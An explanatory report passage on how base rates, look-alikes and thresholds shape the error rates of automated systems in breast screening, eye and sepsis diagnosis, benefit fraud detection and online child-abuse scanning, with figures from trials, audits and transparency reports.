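These images may make the software's errors look easier to correct than they are. Martiniussen and colleagues included only cancer-free mammograms that two radiologists had cleared at the original screening, which excluded look-alikes that both people and software mistook for cancer. The reviewers also knew that none of the women had cancer.

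The German data show how much look-alikes can matter. Radiologists using AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women at first screenings and 6.2 at later ones. About 10% of the women recalled at first screenings had cancer, compared with 24% at later ones, even though the higher base rate should have made first-screening recalls more precise. Precision was lower because radiologists recalled over four times as many women without cancer per 1,000 screened. Women at a first screening have no earlier screening images for comparison, and they tend to be younger, with denser breasts.

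### The spectrum effect

The false positive rate depends on the mix of easy and hard non-targets, and sensitivity depends on the mix of easy and hard targets. Medical researchers call this the *spectrum effect*. The RARE25 organisers changed the base rate by resampling the same images, which does not reveal this effect.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on images of 115,973 women screened in the UK's National Health Service and followed the women's records for 39 months.

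| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Share flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 91% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25% |
| At the next screening, three years later | 789 | 25% |
| All | 2,001 | 54% |

The software's sensitivity on the same images at the same threshold is therefore 91% or 54%, depending on which cancers are counted. Neither figure is simply the right one, because the first counts only cancers that the existing screening process could find, while the second includes some that may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the time of the mammogram. Two equally good products could have very different measured sensitivities if they were tested on different mixes of cancers.

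The mix of women screened also matters within a single programme. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), sensitivity in the MASAI trial's AI group was 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, almost ten percentage points below the overall figure.

Whether the software or the human reader raises more false alarms can depend on a clinic's mix of first-time and returning patients. In the British data on women without cancer, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of those attending for the first time, while the software recalled 7.1%. For returning women, the overall figures imply about 4.5% for the human reader and 6.4% for the software.

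Kelly and colleagues saw a further shift when they installed the software at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the threshold using images from around 2016, on which the software recalled 6.5% of women. At the two screening services that ran the sites, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3%. It still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had before, so the problem was the threshold. After the team raised the threshold, the software's recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

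Adjusting the threshold does not help if the classifier also becomes worse at ranking cases. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, mention a breast MRI model that ranked a random cancer above a random healthy case 84% of the time on a balanced set of images, but 72% of the time on images more like those in screening. Since this measure does not depend on the base rate, the cases must have been harder to tell apart.

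### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

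*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. About 24% of the participants had the eye disease, so roughly three-quarters of the referrals would be right. If only 5% had it and the error rates stayed the same, about 33% of the referrals would be right.

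The software judges more autonomously when a result is negative. A positive result only refers the patient to a specialist, who examines them before any treatment. After a negative result, a year may pass before anyone examines the patient's eyes. At the trial's rates, the software would clear about 720 of every 1,000 patients, including about 30 with the disease. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so another test 12 months later may catch many of these cases in time.

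The trial's error rates also apply only to the 96% of participants whose photographs the software could analyse. But when Google tried a similar system in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, as Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but patients then have to travel to a specialist they may not need. IDx-DR's authorisation also limits the mix of patients it is used on, because it excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy.

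### Clearing the clearly normal

Using a machine to clear healthy patients carries different risks from using one to declare people ill. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing the two. In the study, Transpara was used alongside two radiologists to screen 15,356 German women. The three readers together found 115 cancers.

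| Software's verdict | Women | Cancers | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,223 | 102 | 92% |
| Not suspicious | 14,133 | 13 | 0.09% |

When targets are rare, a flag is usually wrong and a clearance is nearly always right. But a clinic that cleared all 15,356 women without looking at their mammograms would be wrong about only 0.75% of them. The better measure is the share of cancers that the software cleared, which was 11%. In general,

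expected misses = number screened × base rate × (1 − sensitivity)

At the rates in this study, software that screened a million women alone would miss about 850 of the cancers that the three readers could find. Four of the 13 cancers it missed in the study were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Two radiologists missed ten cancers that the software flagged.

One way to reduce misses is to have the software clear only the least suspicious images and leave the rest to people. The German PRAIM study provides an estimate of how many cancers this would miss, because radiologists also read the images that the software tagged as normal. The software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (57%) as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. Without those readings, screening would have missed 1.6% of the cancers it found, or about 97 per million women screened.

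The benefits would also have been large. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose images were tagged normal, about 67 without cancer for each cancer they found. Eisemann and colleagues measured an average reading time of 39 seconds for such images, so reading each one twice would take about 126 hours per cancer found. Screening programmes might find more cancers by spending that time on difficult images.

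Eisemann and colleagues simulated such a policy, with the safety net still in use for suspicious images. In the simulation, the policy found 16.7% more cancers than standard double reading and recalled 15% fewer women. Safety-net alerts preceded 204 cancer diagnoses, whereas radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers in images tagged as normal. However, a programme could use the safety net and still have people read every image, so the safety net's success is not in itself a reason to stop reading those tagged as normal.

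The figure of 45 may also be too low. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 normal-tagged images in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the viewer with the tags, compared with about one in 4,300 in the control group. At the control group's rate, there would have been 61 cancers among all the tagged images. The radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, although the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

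When software clears scans as normal, more of its clearances are wrong where disease is common. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested software on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, 72% of whom had something abnormal. The software correctly cleared 120 of the normal X-rays (28%) and wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but one in 13 of its clearances was wrong. If only 5% of the X-rays had been abnormal, about one clearance in 590 would have been wrong at the same error rates.

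The ten misses may have been no worse than ordinary practice, since the radiologists' original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays. Only one of the ten X-rays showed a finding the researchers classed as critical. The software's maker, Oxipit, obtained European certification for autonomous use in 2022. The software cleared only 8% to 9% of the X-rays in the Danish study, so it would have saved a hospital with similar patients relatively little work.

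In either kind of image, a wrong clearance is also harder to notice than a wrong flag, because further tests expose a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not surface for years. Breast specialists remain cautious for now. In their recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino and colleagues treat AI as an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule.

### A sepsis alarm that failed in a new hospital

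Some medical AIs had less testing than this before hospitals relied on them. Epic, a US maker of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

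The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It ranked a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's documentation. The main problem was the model's likelihood ratio, which was about 2, compared with 55 for AI-supported mammography. Rarity mattered less, since sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays and was roughly eight times as common as breast cancer in the Swedish trial.

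Many seriously ill patients resemble those with sepsis, and the pandemic brought hospitals more of these patients. In a separate 2021 study, Wong and colleagues reported that the share of patients at 24 US hospitals who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of COVID-19. Some of these patients may have had sepsis caused by the virus, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

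Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model did little better than chance, at best, before doctors began to suspect sepsis. Its inputs included signs of that suspicion, such as orders for antibiotics, so its better results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. This should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then needs to test its own version. The original model was useful in a randomised trial in one emergency department, where Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its alerts to doctors and pharmacists who could check each patient at once. Patients whose alerts reached the staff received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

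## Records of automated fraud detection

A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer. But fraud systems often stop a flagged payment before anyone knows whether the flag was right. Banks do this to card payments every day with little controversy. When benefit agencies in Michigan and the UK did it, Michigan's had to refund over $20 million and the UK's had to apologise to claimants.

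### Card payments

The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that fraud accounted for about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024. That total includes large bank transfers, so it doesn't show how often card payments are fraudulent. Counts from Cyprus are a better guide. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports about 15,000 fraudulent card payments there in the first half of 2025. Electronic money had the highest fraud rate of any payment type, at 0.016% of transactions, so fewer than one in 6,250 card payments were fraudulent.

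An average day therefore had about 83 fraudulent card payments among at least 518,000. These statistics do not count the honest payments that banks blocked, so they don't give the precision of the blocks. The table shows what that precision would be on such a day if the banks' software stopped 80% of the frauds, for three assumed false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Precision |
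|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 | 5,179 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 518 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 66 | 52 | 56% |

If the 83 frauds are only those that got past the software, there must have been about 415 attempts, and precision in the middle row would be 39%. Most blocks would still be wrong, even though the false positive rate, 0.1%, is a fifteenth of the rate in the Swedish breast screening trial.

Banks can tolerate wrongful blocks because each one is minor and easy to correct. If 0.1% of legitimate payments were blocked, a customer who makes two card payments a day would be blocked about once in 500 days. The bank can then ask the customer, who knows whether they made the purchase, and release the payment within minutes.

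European rules often require such a check before a payment goes through. Under *strong customer authentication*, payers must prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Banking Authority finds that this authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop. Card losses are significantly higher on transactions outside the EEA, where the requirement does not apply, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025). Those transactions may also be riskier for other reasons, so the difference does not measure the check's effect.

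Asking customers to confirm a payment works less well when a fraudster has tricked them into making it, because they will confirm it as readily as a legitimate one. This type of fraud is growing.

### Michigan's unemployment benefits

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and impose penalties, often without staff involvement. One of its main methods was to compare the weeks for which people claimed benefits with the wages employers reported.

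Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The average would be about $460 a week, so the person would seem to have worked while claiming. Losing a job partway through a quarter is an ordinary way to become unemployed, so the method made legitimate claimants look like people who had worked while claiming. No threshold could have separated the two groups, because a quarterly total does not show which weeks someone worked.

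An early state review of some of the system's fraud findings judged 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Dale (2023), the director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, still cited that figure when describing the system's $78 million replacement. The rates were lower in the full review, where the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 it had passed to an investigator, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

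The gap between 85% and 44% does not show how much the investigators helped, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff also relied on the same averages. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled:

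- In 72%, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.
- In 22.5%, the agency obtained new information from the claimant or considered information that had arrived after its decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all, so there could not have been fraud.
- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

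The first error came from handling data badly, and the second from deciding before the facts were known. The rarity of fraud may also have contributed, but the published figures don't include how many claims MiDAS examined, so one can't calculate by how much.

The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS penalised them for fraud when they had made honest mistakes, which can leave the same mismatch in wage records as a deliberate lie. The 85% may, however, include some real frauds that the agency could no longer prove, because it reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many did not.

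### The UK's housing benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a statistical model to choose which housing benefit claims local councils should review. According to the department's *Appendix A*, the model scores every claim on characteristics such as the claimant's age, gender, savings, dependants and type of tenancy. The department then prioritises the 400,000 highest-scoring claims, which were about 13% of all claims in 2020.

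In the pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk claims that councils reviewed were being paid at the wrong rate. After three years of wider use, the share had fallen to one-third, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the department and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The group estimates that the unnecessary reviews cost about £4.4 million.

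Part of this drop was probably a base-rate effect. The Department for Work and Pensions reported that councils found fewer reductions between April and September 2020 because the pandemic had left fewer claimants with longer hours or higher earnings. But if rarer errors were the only reason precision fell from two-thirds to one-third, the odds that a claim was wrong would have had to fall by three-quarters. A few months of unusual conditions are unlikely to explain a fall that large over three years.

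Look-alikes are another likely cause. Residents of supported housing, which combines accommodation with care or supervision, got high scores because their claims were large and two to three times as likely to end. But a claim also ends when someone makes an ordinary move that the council already knows about, and the reviews were meant to find changes that claimants had not reported. The score also ignored recent reviews, so a household that a council had just cleared could immediately return to the top of the list. The department let councils skip supported-housing claims they had recently checked.

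One in three is still high precision compared with most of the medical systems, and a review is milder than a fraud penalty. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells residents that being selected does not mean the council suspects them of hiding anything, but that their claim will be suspended if they do not complete the review within a month. Someone who is ill or misses the letter can therefore lose their rent money because of a review.

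### The UK's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2024 it tested a way to find claimants who had moved abroad. It gave the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which matched them against airline passenger records. A match meant that a claimant appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

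After the pilot, HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the end of October. The table gives the outcomes as of April 2026, from the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
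| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's random sample makes it possible to isolate the effect of rarity. The matching wrongly flagged 1,938 of the nearly 198,000 people who were presumably eligible, a false positive rate of about 1%. Yet 46% of the matches were wrong, because only about 1% of the sample was ineligible. If ten times as many claimants had moved abroad, about 93% of the matches would have been correct at the same error rates.

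Other errors came from gaps in the data. The records covered intended journeys, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure just before departure. The records covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. Residents of Northern Ireland had the same problem if they flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border. These border cases attracted much of the publicity, but they account for at most 6% of the wrongful suspensions, because only about 800 of the people suspended lived in Northern Ireland.

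Some matches were true look-alikes, in which the travel record was correct but the claimant was still entitled to the money. Some of these claimants had rights under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. The rollout probably added more look-alikes, because the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of the previous 12 months, a change that HMRC noticed only later. Some matches were for trips that ended before the child was born.

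HMRC had also dropped an initial check used in the pilot, in which experienced staff looked for signs of continuing UK employment in payroll tax records. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, and HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, the check cleared 5,327 people. Running it first would have prevented about 38% of the wrongful suspensions, but the other 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments.

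How long they went without money depended on how quickly they could prove where they lived. HMRC stopped payments on the day it opened an enquiry and asked for evidence within a month. People who had flown to EEA countries received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document in which HMRC argued that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". Better classification would have put fewer people in this position, but those flagged would still have had to prove where they lived.

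### Testing HMRC's defence

HMRC told the auditors that its decisions were not automated, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But before the suspensions, staff removed only 5% of the matches, for reasons such as the claimant's death, and did not look for evidence of where the remaining claimants lived. Under this report's definition, the suspensions were autonomous judgments because nobody had confirmed what the matches implied.

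HMRC also cited the pilot as support for stopping payments immediately, since 61% of the claimants whose payments it suspended were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. But even in the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 people who lost their payments were entitled to them.

HMRC thinks precision was lower in the rollout because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also says that the Home Office matched about the same share of claimants in both stages. This gives HMRC's view some support, since many new look-alikes should have raised that share. HMRC could settle the question by asking a random sample of the people it cleared by phone for full evidence.

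HMRC cites estimated savings of £60 million and a low number of complaints. The savings are large, but the estimate leaves out the cost to eligible families. The number of complaints is weaker evidence, because it did not rise even as claimants' calls climbed to around 3,000 a week.

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it added ferry and rail records, put the payroll check back at the start and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. It also gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Of these changes, the time to reply does the most to reduce the harm from each false alarm, although it does not improve precision.

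### People who do not reply or appeal

Agencies often treat a failure to reply as confirmation of a flag. In January 2026, about 5,600 people had not answered HMRC's letters or calls and were "deemed to have left the country", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. If HMRC eventually classed all of them as ineligible, they make up 62% of the 9,010 people it classed that way. Failure to reply is some evidence of emigration, since people who have left will not get letters sent to their old address, but neither will people who have moved within the UK. The rollout's true precision could therefore be well below 38%.

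Interim figures can understate non-compliance, because people who are entitled to the money tend to reply first. GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reports that, at one point, HMRC's chief executive told MPs that only 1,109 cases, about 5%, had been confirmed as non-compliant. HMRC made most of its findings of ineligibility in the following months.

The same assumption affects the housing benefit statistics. If a claimant does not reply and the council ends the claim, the rules allow the council to count this as a "successful review outcome" and record it as a reduction in benefit. The one-third of reviews that found a wrong payment may therefore include cases where the claimant was entitled to everything they received.

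Michigan shows how few errors an agency might notice if it relied on appeals. People appealed 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions they reviewed. At that rate, the appeals would have exposed about 2,000 errors, or 3% of all the findings. The agency's review of cases that people had not appealed led to about 44,000 reversals.

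### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Misses are even harder to count. In the child benefit pilot, nobody checked whether any of the nearly 196,000 unmatched claimants had also moved abroad, so the sensitivity of the matching is unknown. Suppose HMRC had checked 1,000 of them at random and found five living abroad. That would imply about 980 misses among all the unmatched claimants and a sensitivity of about 70%. With only five cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%, but even this range would be better than no estimate.

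The Department for Work and Pensions already checks random samples of claims to estimate how much it overpays. Its *Background information and methodology note* lists 2,976 housing benefit claims in a recent sample, or 0.16% of claimants. If about 13% of them had high risk scores, nearly 2,600 would not have been priorities for review. By comparing the results with the risk scores, the department could estimate the error rate among these lower-scoring claims to within one or two percentage points.

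Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes how staff review a mix of flagged and randomly chosen requests without being told which are which. The random requests provide an estimate of the base rate, which can be compared with the rate among flagged requests. Hiding the flags guards against automation bias, since reviewers can't defer to a flag they don't know about.

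The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If this means a flagged request was three times as likely to be fraudulent as a random one, and if 5% of requests were fraudulent, 15% of the flags would be correct. The model disproportionately flagged non-UK nationals and people aged 45 or over, who then had to provide more evidence.

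The DWP concluded that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate". The random comparison supports the claim that the model finds more fraud than chance would, but it has saved only an estimated £4.4 million since 2022. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If other years were similar, the model saved around £1 per advance.

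A much larger programme shows that reviews can save money even when most of them find nothing. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that 20% of the Universal Credit claims the department chose for its Targeted Case Review in 2024–25 were incorrect, when it had expected 24%. The programme still exceeded its savings target by 11%. An agency with a savings target gets credit for each overpayment it finds and no penalty for the time the other four in five claimants spend proving their claims are correct.

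## Records of content moderation and message scanning

Benefit agencies score millions of claims a year, while the largest online platforms check billions of posts, photos and messages. At that scale, a false positive rate that would be excellent in a clinic can produce a million false alarms a day. The actual number depends largely on whether the platform searches for copies of known prohibited files or tries to recognise new ones.

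### Matching known files and classifying new ones

To find copies of known files, a platform computes a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of each upload and compares it with the hashes of files that analysts have confirmed as illegal. Some hashes match only exact copies, but perceptual hashes also match cropped, resized or filtered copies.

Fingerprint matching has few natural look-alikes, because it compares files without interpreting what they show. A photo of a toddler in the bath is about as unlikely to match as a photo of a car. But people can make look-alikes on purpose. In 2021, weeks after Apple announced a scanning system based on a fingerprinting method called NeuralHash, programmers produced a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a picture of a dog.

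Matching can't find material that nobody has catalogued. To find it, platforms use classifiers trained to recognise features such as nudity and a child's apparent age, or patterns in a conversation. Innocent family photos and chats have many of the same features, just as the harmless sentences in HateCheck used the vocabulary of hate speech.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error figures for both techniques from companies that scan for child sexual abuse. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected ten of the 1,834 items that its fingerprint matching had flagged in the EU, or 0.54%. At Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged by tools that detect new abuse images and *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, down from 20% the year before.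 The two services have different users, so the technique may not explain the whole gap between them.

Google's ten errors could have come from mistakes in the database rather than chance resemblances. If someone put a legal image in the database by mistake, even a perfect match to it is an error. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn therefore have analysts check the database entries as well as the matches.

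### Scanning a billion items a day

Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child abuse material, or 2.7 per million. The true base rate must be somewhat higher, since scanning misses some material, but the measured rate is a reasonable starting point.

Suppose a platform scans a billion items a day at that base rate, so that 2,700 of them are targets. The software catches 90% of those. The table shows the results for three false positive rates.

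| False positive rate | Targets found per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,430 | 1,000,000 | 0.24% |
| 1 in a million | 2,430 | 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 2,430 | 0.02 | Over 99.99% |

If a reviewer needed ten seconds per flag, the platform in the first row would need about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A large company could afford that, but its staff would view a million harmless and often private items a day to find 2,430 illegal ones.

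The rate in the first row comes from the European Commission, which reports that a classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit, can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision and false positive rate are different measures. With 90% sensitivity, both figures are correct only if about one item in ten is a target, a proportion that a test set might have but a messaging service would not.

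The rate in the last row is an estimate for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used fingerprinting tool, given in testimony to the US Congress in 2019. The Commission does not specify whether the rate applies to each image or to each comparison with a database entry. If it applied to each comparison and the database held a million fingerprints, the platform would get about 20,000 false alarms a day.

Google's figures suggest that matching does much better than that in practice. If its base rate was similar to Microsoft's, ten errors for every 1,824 correct matches imply a false positive rate of about one in 70 million. The platform in the example would then get about 15 false alarms a day, far more than the PhotoDNA estimate implies but few enough for one person to check in a morning.

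The base rate also varies between services. LinkedIn found three illegal items among about 49 million images and videos from the EU in 2023 and 2024, or one in 16 million. Microsoft found one in 370,000. At LinkedIn's rate, precision in the middle row would fall from 71% to about 5%. Three items are too few for a reliable estimate, but a professional network plausibly has much less of this material than a file-storage service.

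### What platforms disclose about their errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. It also gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, people in the EU challenged about 165 million decisions between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

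Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The 30% and 52% figures don't measure how often platforms make mistakes because, as in Michigan, many people never appeal, and those who do mostly think they have a good case. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 10,000 of which break its rules. Its software removes 9,000 of these and 1,000 harmless posts. The owners of 500 removed posts appeal, and the platform restores 300.

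| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1,000 of 990,000 harmless posts | 0.1% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 1,000 of 10,000 removals | 10% |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 300 of 500 appeals | 60% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 300 of 10,000 removals | 3% |

All four figures describe the same software on the same day, and a company could call any of them its error rate. If the platform made appeals easier and another 1,000 people appealed without success, the reversal rate would fall from 60% to 20%, even though the software had not changed. None of the four includes the 1,000 rule-breaking posts that the software missed.

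Companies that scan for child abuse material use different measures. In the EU in 2024, Meta acted on 1.5 million items and restored about 1,800, and it reported an error ratio (the last measure in the table) of 0.12%. Users had appealed over 76,900 items, so the reversal rate on appeal was 2.3%. Nobody knows how many of the other 1.42 million decisions were wrong. LinkedIn reported an error ratio of 0%, calculated from zero reversals and zero appeals.

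Yubo's figures show that appeals can be a misleading measure of a classifier's accuracy. In 2024 the company received 31 complaints about child-safety suspensions in the EU and restored none of the accounts, but its moderators had found nothing to act on in 13% of the cases the classifier flagged. They removed these errors before anyone could appeal, so the appeals reflect the combined work of the classifier and the moderators.

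A better method is for independent reviewers to check a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed. This would give the second figure in the table. The platform could then calculate the first from the total number of items scanned and an estimate of how many were harmless.

### Family photos and teenagers' messages

In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times wrote about two fathers whom Google had reported for child abuse. One of them, in San Francisco, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse wanted a doctor to see them before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number.

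The police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not tell him by phone or email because Google had cut off both. Google still refused to restore the account. The second father, in Houston, had taken photos for his son's paediatrician, and the police cleared him too.

Google had people review what its classifier flagged, but they had little more to go on than the classifier did. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the San Francisco photos. It also considered a video in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, to be problematic. Such a video could come from an ordinary family or an abusive one, and the police could tell which because they had the father's messages and other records.

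Consensual images between teenagers are an even harder case. Some countries permit two 17-year-olds to exchange intimate pictures, but the same picture is illegal if an adult obtained it by threats. The image doesn't show consent or the recipient's age, so no image classifier can separate the two cases. The interim EU law on scanning, the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), leaves policy on consensual activity between young people to member states. A company that scans across the EU therefore faces several definitions of what it should detect.

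For grooming, the law requires evidence beyond the words of a chat, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. This would help distinguish grooming from flirting between two teenagers, but would help less with messages from an affectionate uncle or a sports coach who often writes to children.

Wrongful bans can continue even when users have a right to appeal. In 2025, more than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram, and some had received notices accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. It admitted a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

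These cases show that a failed appeal is weak evidence of guilt. If the BBC had not intervened, Meta would have counted those bans as correct in its statistics. The cases don't show how often Meta was wrong, because people who contact a journalist are not a random sample.

### How many reports describe a crime

Companies send most of their reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to police forces around the world. Germany received 205,728 reports in 2024. According to its Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), 99,375 of them, or 48%, involved nothing criminal under German law.

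Of 4,192 reports in 2020, Irish police confirmed about 20% as child abuse material and classed about 11% as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The rest fell into neither group. Such a report may show someone whose age the police cannot determine, or lack the information needed to identify a suspect.

The 48% in Germany and Google's 0.54% are compatible because Google's reviewers check whether an image meets the company's definition of abuse material, while the German police ask whether someone committed a crime under German law. The German total also includes reports from other companies, some based on classifiers or user complaints. So the 48% is the more relevant figure for someone the police may visit, but it is not the error rate of the scanning software.

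Of the other countries, only Belgium told the Commission how many reports were suitable for investigation, and its 2024 count included only those reports. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or about one case for every five reports. The remaining reports were not necessarily mistakes, since several reports can concern the same person. Sweden gives this as one reason it has fewer investigations than reports, and adds that some reports do not describe a crime under Swedish law.

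### The children and offenders found

The main argument for scanning is that it finds child victims whom nobody would otherwise have found. EU countries reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figure includes cases unrelated to the internet. The European Commission therefore could not calculate how many children were found because of scanning, though it inferred that the number was significant.

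Figures are clearer from countries that count more narrowly. Austria identified 13 children from NCMEC reports in 2023 and six in 2024. Sweden identified 28 in 2023 and 118 in 2024. It also linked 232 convictions over three years to such reports, but only 14 were in 2024, probably in part because the count includes only final judgments.

Austria received over 18,000 reports in 2024, or about 3,000 for each child identified. The ratio is high partly because many reports concern old images of children who live elsewhere or whom police identified long ago. Such a report can still expose an offender, and removing the image spares the victim further circulation. Rescuing one child may also justify a great deal of unproductive police work, as long as the people wrongly reported do not suffer too much harm.

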